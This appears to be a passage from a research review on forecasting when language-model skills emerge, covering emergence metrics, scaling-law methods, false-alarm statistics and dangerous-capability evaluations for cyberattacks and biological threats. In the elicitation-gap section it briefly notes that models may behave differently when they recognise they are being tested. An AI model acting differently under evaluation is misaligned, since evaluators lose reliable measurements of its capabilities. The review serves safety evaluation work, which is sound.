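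Knowing the order helps the observer in run 3. At 80 billion tokens, the dates from run 1 suggest that the model can already identify indirect objects. But it can't yet continue a list, a skill that usually comes first, so the observer would correctly expect that it can't identify indirect objects either.

The observer can't predict from the order of the skills when the last one will appear. In run 1, it appeared 20 billion tokens after the list skill. Applying that gap to run 2 gives a forecast of 70 billion tokens, which is 90 billion too early. In run 3, the forecast is 110 billion, only 10 billion too early. At 100 billion tokens in run 2, the observer can't tell whether the skill is late or will never appear. If training stopped at 150 billion, the run would look like evidence that a model of this size can't learn the skill, even though it appeared in the other two runs.

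## Forecasting a skill before a model shows it

Chance limits how precisely anyone can say when a skill will appear, but an inexact forecast can still be useful. Researchers have tried to use models that still fail a test to predict how stronger models will score, then checked the predictions against those models. Most of their methods replace the pass-or-fail score with a measure that already improves in weak models. In the best cases, the predictions were accurate on known benchmarks, though few of these checks were blind. Much less work has tested warnings that a skill is about to appear within a single training run, where false alarms are a serious problem.

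### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which small models scored about as well as guessing and large ones suddenly did much better. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extending the trend in smaller models' scores. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters.

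People can easily misread a score that stays flat as models get larger. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

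Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

exact-match accuracy = p^L

For an answer of 10 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match accuracy |
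|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 makes 40% fewer errors, but its score on a test of 100 questions rises only from almost certainly zero to about three right answers. An equal improvement, from 0.7 to 0.9, adds 32 more right answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in skill come from how the skill is measured, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The jumps became smooth curves when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they kept exact-match scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also created artificial jumps in image networks by choosing a strict score.

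In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Both metrics are very common, so many of these abilities would appear under them anyway, which makes the figure less informative.

### What a smoother score leaves open

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat. But they couldn't predict from the loss the model size at which accuracy would start to rise, which a forecaster needs to know.

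The formula above isn't enough for a forecast either, because it assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. If a model with p = 0.7 tends to get answers entirely right or entirely wrong, its exact-match accuracy could be as high as 70% instead of 3%. A small error in p also produces a larger error in predicted accuracy. A forecaster who expects p = 0.85 when the true value is 0.90 would predict 20% accuracy instead of 35%.

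Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that the probability of the correct answer still stayed flat before rising on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. For MMLU, part of the rise may come from models learning to answer by letter, as Gu and colleagues observed. Learning to answer by letter can't explain why Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of a single token jump between neighbouring checkpoints. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores and still reports abrupt changes in continuous internal measures.

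The scoring argument therefore explains many jumps, especially on long answers, but not all. It also gives forecasters a reason to look for a measure that improves while accuracy is still near zero, and for a tested way to convert that measure into accuracy.

### A larger model or a later checkpoint

A developer can forecast the skills of a larger model to decide whether to train it, or the skills of a later checkpoint in a current run to decide whether to continue the run.

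Forecasters can predict a larger model's skills by comparing several finished smaller models, but the larger model may have different data or a different training recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can change scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute, so a forecast based on pretraining compute alone may be wrong for the released model. The new model also has its own random seed, so if only some runs of a given size ever learn a skill, the forecast should be a probability.

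When someone forecasts a skill at a later checkpoint, the model, the seed and usually the data stay the same. But the forecaster has only one curve and must extend it through later changes in training, such as a falling learning rate or a switch to richer data.

Researchers usually express how far ahead they forecast as a ratio of training compute. Within a single run at a steady pace, a ratio of 4 means the forecast is made a quarter of the way through, or on day 11 of the 44 days that the largest Olmo 3 model took. When the forecast is for a larger model, the ratio doesn't translate into calendar time, because the developer may start the next run tomorrow or in a year.

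### Counting very rare successes

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary test will almost certainly record zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such small success rates with a method called PassUntil:

1. Have the model generate an answer at random, and check it.
2. Repeat until it has given one or two right answers, or until it reaches a limit such as 100,000 attempts.
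3. Divide the number of right answers by the number of attempts.

They then assumed that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of the number of parameters N, which gives

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line, ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α ln N, which a forecaster can extend. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds in 0.01% of attempts and one with 400 million succeeds in 0.1%. The negative logarithm of the success rate falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each fourfold increase in size, the success rate will be about 0.6% at 1.6 billion parameters and 2% at 6.4 billion.

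Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data and used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the score of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each question. For questions that small models almost never answered correctly, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
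|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The match on the first coding test must be partly luck, because one or two successes per question give only a rough estimate of the success rate on that question. The forecast also covered only a small increase in compute. Hu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest.

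The method takes a lot of computation for skills that are still very weak, since a model with a success rate of one in 100,000 needs about 100,000 attempts to succeed once. It also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where the many correct guesses hide any small improvement.

More worryingly, success grew faster than the formula allows on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples. (On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, which left gaps in the curve.) A forecast from small models would then be too low, and the skill would arrive earlier than expected. Multi-step reasoning can't explain the faster growth, because Hu and colleagues proved that chaining steps which each follow the formula makes success grow more slowly. They suggest that a model has several internal ways of solving a task and that a better one takes over as the model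 grows. This fits their curves, but they didn't look inside the models to check it.

### Fine-tuning weak models to see what comes next

Snell and colleagues asked whether a little extra training could bring a skill forward. They fine-tuned weak models on a task and found that the models started to improve on it at an earlier stage of pretraining. The more examples they used, the earlier the improvement began. Their forecast runs this relationship backwards:

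1. Take checkpoints of a small model that still scores near chance.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, D.
3. For each D, find the pretraining loss E at which the score begins to rise.
4. Fit a curve to how E depends on D, and extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

They describe the score as flat until the loss L drops below E, and then rising in a straight line:

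score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B, with E = k × (ln D)^α + C

For instance, suppose the score starts to rise at a loss of 2.1 with 4,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.0 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 250. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the required loss by 0.1. Going from 250 examples to the five in a prompt is nearly three more fourfold cuts, so the forecaster would expect the skill to appear without fine-tuning at a loss of about 1.6.

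The researchers fitted these curves using checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to see where scores actually began to rise. The method depends on models of different sizes performing alike at the same pretraining loss, which they did here. It therefore predicts the loss at which scores begin to rise, which either a larger model or a longer training run might reach.

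A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. Successful forecasts of the start of improvement used up to 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of grammar) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, however, a forecast with a smaller reduction in compute failed.

A tolerance of 0.1 in loss can also cover a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues predicted when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16%. They expected this to happen at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. If a difference of 0.15 separates a 70-billion-parameter model from one more than four times its size, an error of 0.1 could account for much of that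 difference in size. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because no LLaMA 2 model that large exists.

Fine-tuning is also useful for early warning because if a few hundred examples can bring out a skill, anyone able to train the model can already obtain it. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals a skill that was already there or speeds up its formation. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

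### Giving weak models part of the answer

The longest forecast of a larger model comes from November 2026. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a test easier by giving the model hints, and increase the help in small steps until weak models begin to succeed. They used three kinds of hint:

- the beginning of a worked solution
- the whole solution with some of its words hidden
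- a stronger model that has seen the solution and influences each token the weaker model writes

They found that more help and more compute have similar effects on the score. In a simplified form of their law,

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

where C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute and H is the amount of help. Suppose β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −47. A model trained with 10²⁰ operations then scores 0.1% without help and 27% with H = 1. A model with 1,000 times as much compute also scores 27%, but without help. A forecaster can therefore learn from small models how much compute a given hint is worth, then use the law to predict what a large model will do without one. The full version adds a lowest and a highest possible score.

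Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a series of open models trained with one recipe on 12 compute budgets. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and fitting it to models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and hard tests, giving models part of the solution as a hint reduced the typical prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

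The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. When every small model scores near zero, the ordinary curve has almost no data to extrapolate from, and in one case it predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, a prediction any sensible forecaster would have rejected. The researchers also had the large models' scores when they chose the form of their law, so this wasn't a blind test. The 3-point result comes from the strongest kind of hint, which needs a suitable stronger model. With the other two kinds, individual forecasts on Delphi were far off beyond a tenfold increase in compute. One was too high and the other too low, so averaging them cancelled part of the error.

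Random variation between runs greatly affected the forecast error. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several seeds at most budgets, but 10.2 points with only the original runs, mostly one per budget. A developer would therefore need to repeat the small runs, which is practical at that size. The method also needs a correct worked solution for each question. For a dangerous task, experts would have to write solutions that could do harm if they leaked.

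### Following an expert's solution, token by token

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, forecast how later checkpoints of a single training run will perform. They measure how well the model predicts each token of a correct solution written by an expert or a strong model, rather than asking it to solve the problem itself. A model that can't yet find the key step in a proof may still give that step a high probability when given the preceding steps.

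They calculate ten measures, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable. Each measure has eight versions that give more weight to different tokens, such as rare ones or those where the model's predictions are uncertain. For each benchmark, they pick the version that extrapolates best within the early checkpoints, then fit a curve that maps it to accuracy.

The curves for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 were fitted on checkpoints up to step 80,000 and tested at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. Their average error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on general loss and 5.5 for one based on the number of steps.

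The errors behind this average vary widely from test to test. The new method was the most accurate on five of the ten tests, with errors of 0.1 points on MMLU and 0.3 on HellaSwag. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it was off by 6.9 points, while the curve based on training steps was almost exactly right. Each error comes from one final checkpoint of one model, so some of these differences are probably noise.

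To use a curve that relates the measure to accuracy, a forecaster at step 80,000 would also have to predict the measure's value at the final checkpoint. Patel and colleagues tested this kind of prediction separately, over a shorter range. They fitted power laws of the form a − b × t^(−c) to checkpoints up to step 350,000 and extended them to about four times as much training. On six hard reasoning tests, the average error was 3% of the measure's range. They did not forecast accuracy on those tests, where early checkpoints score near zero and an early warning would be most valuable.

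### Forecasting through a few shared skills

The methods so far forecast each test separately. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, instead forecast a few broad skills and derive the test scores from them. For each skill,

skill level = family's efficiency + β₁ ln s + β₂ ln t + β₃ (ln s × ln t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. All model families share the three β values, and each family has its own efficiency, which covers things like the quality of its data. A weighted sum of the skills then gives the score on each benchmark, through an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing level.

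Because so much is shared, a forecaster needs only one small model from a new family to estimate the family's efficiency and predict the scores of its larger models. The researchers tested this on 12 benchmarks and 30 families, leaving out the larger models of one family at a time. Their errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated each benchmark separately. They also predicted with reasonable accuracy how well the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would write code, using skills estimated without that model.

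When they used three skills, they interpreted them as reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size and only a little on the number of training tokens, while knowledge depended strongly on both. If the same held within a single training run, a developer would expect knowledge to keep growing late in training and reasoning to improve less. The data don't show this directly, because they come from finished models rather than checkpoints.

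The skills are also too broad to use for predicting a particular new ability. Their names are the researchers' interpretation, and instruction following became mixed with other skills when the researchers fitted two skills instead of three. If no model in the data can do something, the scores contain no information about how that ability will grow.

### Many tasks have no trend to extend

All these forecasts assume that performance follows a regular curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved smoothly as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to reveal a trend, or showed no trend.

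The trend could also depend on details of the test. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another. The two studies used similar data but differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. For one conversation test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

Some of these failures reflect the experiments more than the skills. One study found no trend on BoolQ, apparently because its models were too similar in loss, and a trend appeared across a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues measured how well simple curves fitted existing scores, so the 39% isn't a success rate for forecasts. Better measures may make some tasks predictable, as hints did for GSM8K. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that extrapolation remains difficult even with carefully chosen metrics, and proposes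 learning the shape of the curves from data instead of assuming a formula.

Before relying on a method for early warning, a forecaster has to show that it works on the particular skill. This is hardest when no model has yet shown the skill, because there are no past cases to test the method on. The closest substitute is to test it on similar skills that earlier models acquired.

### A warning tested on runs where nothing happens

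A method that predicts a skill in every training run will never miss it, so testing whether a method is useful also requires runs in which the skill never appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, deliberately created such runs for one skill in very small models.

Howe forecast when a model would learn to copy repeated text with induction heads, using the formation of the previous-token heads they depend on as the warning sign. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. The warning came when attention to previous tokens passed a fixed level, typically 975 steps before the model could copy, or about 15% of the run so far. A rule based on the training loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when they learned to copy, but it gave only 50 steps of warning.

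The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the midpoint would have been off by at most 875 steps. Howe's forecasts gave a window only 300 steps wide, and the models learned to copy within it in all 15 held-out runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecasts were then correct in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language.

To test for false alarms, Howe trained ten models on text without repetition and five models with only one layer, none of which could learn to copy in this way. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. In another artificial language, where looking at the previous token was useful for a different reason, it went off in all ten runs in which copying was impossible. Requiring copying to improve slightly at the same time removed all ten false alarms and still typically gave 1,900 steps of warning. However,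 zero false alarms in ten runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

The time between alarm and skill more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size. Across 80 runs, the alarm came after about 84% of the training steps needed for the skill to appear, so multiplying the alarm's step by 1.19 gave a better estimate than adding a fixed number of steps. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the skill should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800, based on multipliers of 1.11 to 1.36. The multiplier stayed within that range in all five runs at a new learning rate.

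In public checkpoints of larger models, previous-token heads also appear before copying, but the checkpoints are too far apart to time the gap closely. OLMo 2 had previous-token heads but couldn't yet copy at 1 billion tokens, and it could copy by the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion. At the pace of the largest Olmo 3 model, training on 20 billion tokens would take less than four hours.

Howe's approach needs a known warning sign, repeated training runs and a way to block the skill, and developers of the largest models rarely have any of these. A monitor can also stop giving advance warning when the training process changes. In Howe's experiments on grokking, the monitor that best avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs, but gave no advance warning when an intervention changed the training process.

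### Two hundred skills and twenty checkpoints

Howe watched for one skill, but a developer who tracks 200 skills at 20 checkpoints runs 4,000 tests. A false-alarm rate of 1% per test would produce about 40 false alarms. If ten skills appear and the tests catch all of them, only about one in five of the roughly 50 alarms will be real.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 4,000 tests below 5%, each test can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.05/4,000, or one in 80,000.

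This makes the alarm slower. On a test of 200 four-option questions, guessing gives 25%. A 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at about 33%, and the Bonferroni correction raises it to about 39%. If accuracy rises from 25% by 3 points per checkpoint and the skill becomes dangerous at 55%, the model reaches that level at the tenth checkpoint. It will typically pass the 33% threshold at the third checkpoint and the 39% threshold at the fifth, so the correction reduces the lead from seven checkpoints to five. With 20 checkpoints in a 44-day run, that delays the alarm by more than four days.

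Other corrections lose less time:

| Rule | Expected false alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 1% | 40 | None |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.05 | Two checkpoints in this example |
| Two alarms in a row, if errors are independent | 0.4 | One checkpoint |
| Two alarms in a row, if 30% of false alarms repeat | 11 | One checkpoint |
| Immediate second test at 1% with new questions | 0.4 | About 40 extra tests |

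Waiting for two alarms in a row works poorly if the developer tests both checkpoints on the same questions, because a lucky guess at one checkpoint is likely to recur at the next. The developer can avoid this problem by testing the same checkpoint on new questions, which can be done within hours. However, the second test may miss some real skills, and it can't correct a flaw that all the questions share, such as a shortcut to the answer.

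A developer might also accept some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows this by ranking the results at a checkpoint from least to most likely to arise by chance. To keep false alarms to about 10% of all alarms among 200 skills, the k-th result must have a probability of arising by chance below k × 0.1/200. If ten skills appear together, the tenth only needs a probability below 0.5%, but a skill that appears alone needs one below 0.05%, so the method helps least with a single unexpected skill.

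The threshold can vary by skill. If ten of the 200 are dangerous, the developer can keep the 1% threshold for those ten and expect only two false alarms from them in the whole run. The stricter thresholds, and the delays they cause, then apply only to the other 190.

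## Dangerous capabilities broken into component skills

To choose which skills need the most sensitive alarms, a developer must work out what a model would need to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or to act for a long time without supervision. Evaluators already divide such tasks into stages and give credit for each one. But they have used these tests almost entirely on finished models, so there is little direct evidence about when during training a model becomes able to complete each stage. Results from 2026 also suggest that scores on separate component skills are a weaker warning than progress through the whole task.

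### The stages of a cyberattack

Google DeepMind's approach to cyber evaluation comes from Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. It uses a standard list of seven attack stages, from studying the target to carrying out the attacker's final aim, and has four steps:

1. Collect typical attacks. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack.
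2. Find the bottlenecks, which are the stages that cost human attackers the most time, effort or expertise.
3. Test models on the skills needed at those stages.
4. Estimate how much a model would reduce the cost of each stage.

They tried this on one finished model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished challenges. The model had 30 commands in which to find a hidden piece of text, and it got no credit for coming close. It solved 11 challenges. The paper gives only percentages for four groups of skills, but if each challenge belongs to one group, only one set of group sizes fits both the percentages and the totals:

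| Skill group | Solve rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malicious software | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information | 11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting weaknesses | 6% | 1 of 16 |

The overall score of 22% doesn't show these differences. The groups are small, though, and one more success would have doubled the rate in either of the last two.

Knowing the bottlenecks helps a developer decide which scores to watch. Improvement at a stage that attackers already find easy changes little, but a model that improves at a bottleneck could make an attack practical even if it can't do the other stages, because people can carry those out. Many of Gemini's failures, however, came from small errors in commands or from repeating minor variations of a failed idea. These are general weaknesses in accuracy and planning, and a model could overcome them through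 training unrelated to cyberattacks.

### Partial credit along a chain of steps

Separate challenges can't show whether a model can carry out the stages of an attack one after another. Testers therefore also build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model attempts a whole attack alone, and count the steps it completes. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind were already scoring AI agents by milestones in their 2024 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*.

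A simple model of a 32-step attack shows why partial credit helps. Suppose each step succeeds with the same probability q and an attempt ends at the first failure. Then

chance of finishing = q³²

average steps completed = q(1 − q³²)/(1 − q)

| Chance of success per step | Average steps completed | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

A model with a 90% chance of completing each step would probably fail all ten attempts, but its average of nearly nine completed steps would show that it was making progress.

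In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which includes results from a cyber range called The Last Ones. The testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of ten attempts, making it the first model to complete the range. If the testers had counted only finished attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, even though it got halfway on average.

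The average can also make a model look closer to finishing than it is. If all the steps were equally hard, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of attempts, and one averaging 22 would finish about 46%. The actual models finished 0% and 30%. With only ten attempts per model, luck could explain these differences, but we would also expect them if some of the later steps are harder. Testers should record where each attempt stops as well as the average. The range also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so reaching a given step there doesn't mean a model could do the same against a well-defended company.

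When a model stalls, it may lack the skill for the next step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. The AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), notes that counting steps can't show which explanation is right. A tester could try to find out by starting new attempts at the step where the model stalled, with the earlier steps already done. If the model then succeeded, it had the skill but had failed to sustain the longer attempt.

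Testers also measure autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AI Security Institute, May 2026) measures length as the time a human expert would need for cyber tasks on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from data on software tasks by METR, a research non-profit. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above the cyber trend. These trends compare models released at different times, so a developer can't use them to predict how quickly autonomy will grow within one training run.

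### Two checkpoints of one model

The May report also compares two checkpoints of the same model. After testing Mythos Preview in April, the testers received a newer checkpoint. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint had never finished, in three of ten. The AI Security Institute concludes that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change an estimate of what the best models can do.

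The evidence for that improvement is only suggestive. If two equally capable checkpoints had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. On Cooling Tower, an equally capable newer checkpoint would get all three successes about 11% of the time, assuming ten attempts each. The testers don't state how much training separated the checkpoints or what kind it was, so we can't use the comparison to estimate lead time in tokens or days.

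Finished models have also improved too abruptly at completing attacks for anyone to extrapolate a trend. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed attempt, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the two Astra models completed 23 attempts in total, and a configuration error gave all the models more initial access than intended. Testers also have more trouble giving partial credit on such a range, because they can't list the steps of a route they haven't planned.

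Developers' forecasts can also be wrong. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, it expected a rival to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By the end of April, GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones.

### Staged progression in disclosing a biological threat

Biological threats are difficult to use as tests because someone has to know the right answer while it is still absent from the model's training data. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, took advantage of a rare opportunity in late 2024, shortly before the publication of a technical report on mirror bacteria, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The study defines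 four stages by how much the person asking has to know:

- Stage 1: the model can't reason correctly about the threat, even with guidance from an expert who already knows about it.
- Stage 2: it can do so only with guidance from such an expert.
- Stage 3: it can reveal the threat to an expert who doesn't know about it.
- Stage 4: it can reveal the threat to an unskilled person.

Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used only web search. Esvelt, one of the report's authors, also questioned Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku while trying not to give away any of the answers. The scores, out of 100, were:

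| Source of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Sonnet and web search | 28 |
| Biologists with web search only | 43 |
| A 2010 magazine article, for comparison | 36 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Esvelt places Haiku at stage 1 and Sonnet at stage 2, and suggests that the move to stage 2 could warn developers before ordinary experts can get the same information.

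The difference between 28 and 80 is good evidence that an informed questioner can sometimes get much more out of a model than other experts can. The evidence for a progression is much weaker. Sonnet and Haiku are finished models of different sizes, not earlier and later checkpoints, and no model in the study reached stage 3 or 4. One person who knew the answers guided both models, and Esvelt can't be sure that they received equal help. Copies of Sonnet also graded all the answers, including Sonnet's own. Esvelt calls the work a case study and warns that a model could skip a stage. A developer could measure the time between stages 2 and 3, which this study doesn't estimate, by repeating the guided test at successive checkpoints.

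### Tracing hazardous knowledge to the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training text could keep a model from learning hazardous biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They used unfiltered text for one model and, for the others, filtered out documents likely to contain biological knowledge with dangerous uses.

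They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, and the researchers trained their models only until they reached about 50%. A developer following the raw score could therefore mistake a test-taking habit for knowledge. To reduce this problem, they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of 1,273. They also used a cloze version, in which the model doesn't see the options. Three of their models scored as follows:

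| Filtering of the training text | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword filter, then a more selective filter in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the cloze test, both filtered models scored about as well as guessing. The model in the last row lost almost 10 points on that test but only 0.1 on MMLU, so a developer who saw only the MMLU scores could not have told which of the two models had the hazardous knowledge.

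These results compare finished models. O'Brien and colleagues also released intermediate checkpoints for most of the models, which other researchers could use to see when the filtered and unfiltered models begin to differ. Like Howe's training runs without repeated text, the filtered runs would be especially useful for measuring false alarms.

The model might also acquire the knowledge late in training. The last 50 billion tokens contained extra scientific text, chosen partly to raise the WMDP-Bio score of the unfiltered model. If most of the knowledge came from that stage, even a trend that fit the first 500 billion tokens perfectly would not predict it. The release includes checkpoints from just before this stage, so researchers can check whether most of the knowledge came from it.

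### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance anyone can get from a model and its score on a direct test. It is likely to be especially large for pretraining checkpoints on cyber ranges. These checkpoints haven't had the post-training that teaches a model to use tools, read the results and keep trying after a failure, so they would probably score close to zero even if they already knew a lot about computer security.

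Finished models have an elicitation gap too. In its tests of separate cyber skills, the AI Security Institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Without this limit, recent models succeed so often that the testers can't calculate how long a task the models can handle. On the ranges, the limit is 100 million tokens, and the testers expect a higher limit to improve performance further. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

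Light fine-tuning can close part of the gap. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, it brought forward the point at which models began to improve on a task. How much it recovers depends on what the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in biology by applying circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text, to a model that had learned the material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid the protection. The same articles did not have this effect on models that had never been trained on the hazardous text. Those models also largely resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, which is a lot of fine-tuning but less than a thousandth of the text used in their original training.

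A developer who fine-tunes a checkpoint on hazardous material can't be sure whether the gain comes from what the model already knew or from the new text. A filtered model could serve as a control. In an invented example, fine-tuning raises an ordinary checkpoint from 30% to 55% and a filtered one from 25% to 33%. The filtered model's 8-point gain must come from the fine-tuning text, so roughly 17 points of the ordinary checkpoint's 25-point gain reflect earlier learning. This assumes both models learn equally well from the new text.

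These experiments concern factual knowledge. They don't show how much light fine-tuning would restore a model's ability to use tools through a 20-hour attack. A checkpoint may need few examples to learn to issue commands in the right form, but far more to learn to recover from mistakes over hundreds of steps. Until someone measures this, a low score from a lightly fine-tuned checkpoint is weak evidence that the final model will be safe.

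### Do the components warn of the whole?

Tracking component skills is useful because they can improve while the complete task still seems impossible, as with Opus 4.6's 16 steps. Simple questions also work well for testing pretraining checkpoints, which can answer them long before they can operate a computer. If a dangerous task really requires a skill that a model lacks, the model can't complete the task alone.

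The main objection is that most components are ordinary skills that every strong model has. Results for finished models largely support this objection. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models, two of them specialised for coding, scored between 78% and 86% on the full WMDP-Bio test. Since even coding models have this knowledge, testing for it does little to identify which models could help with a biological weapon.

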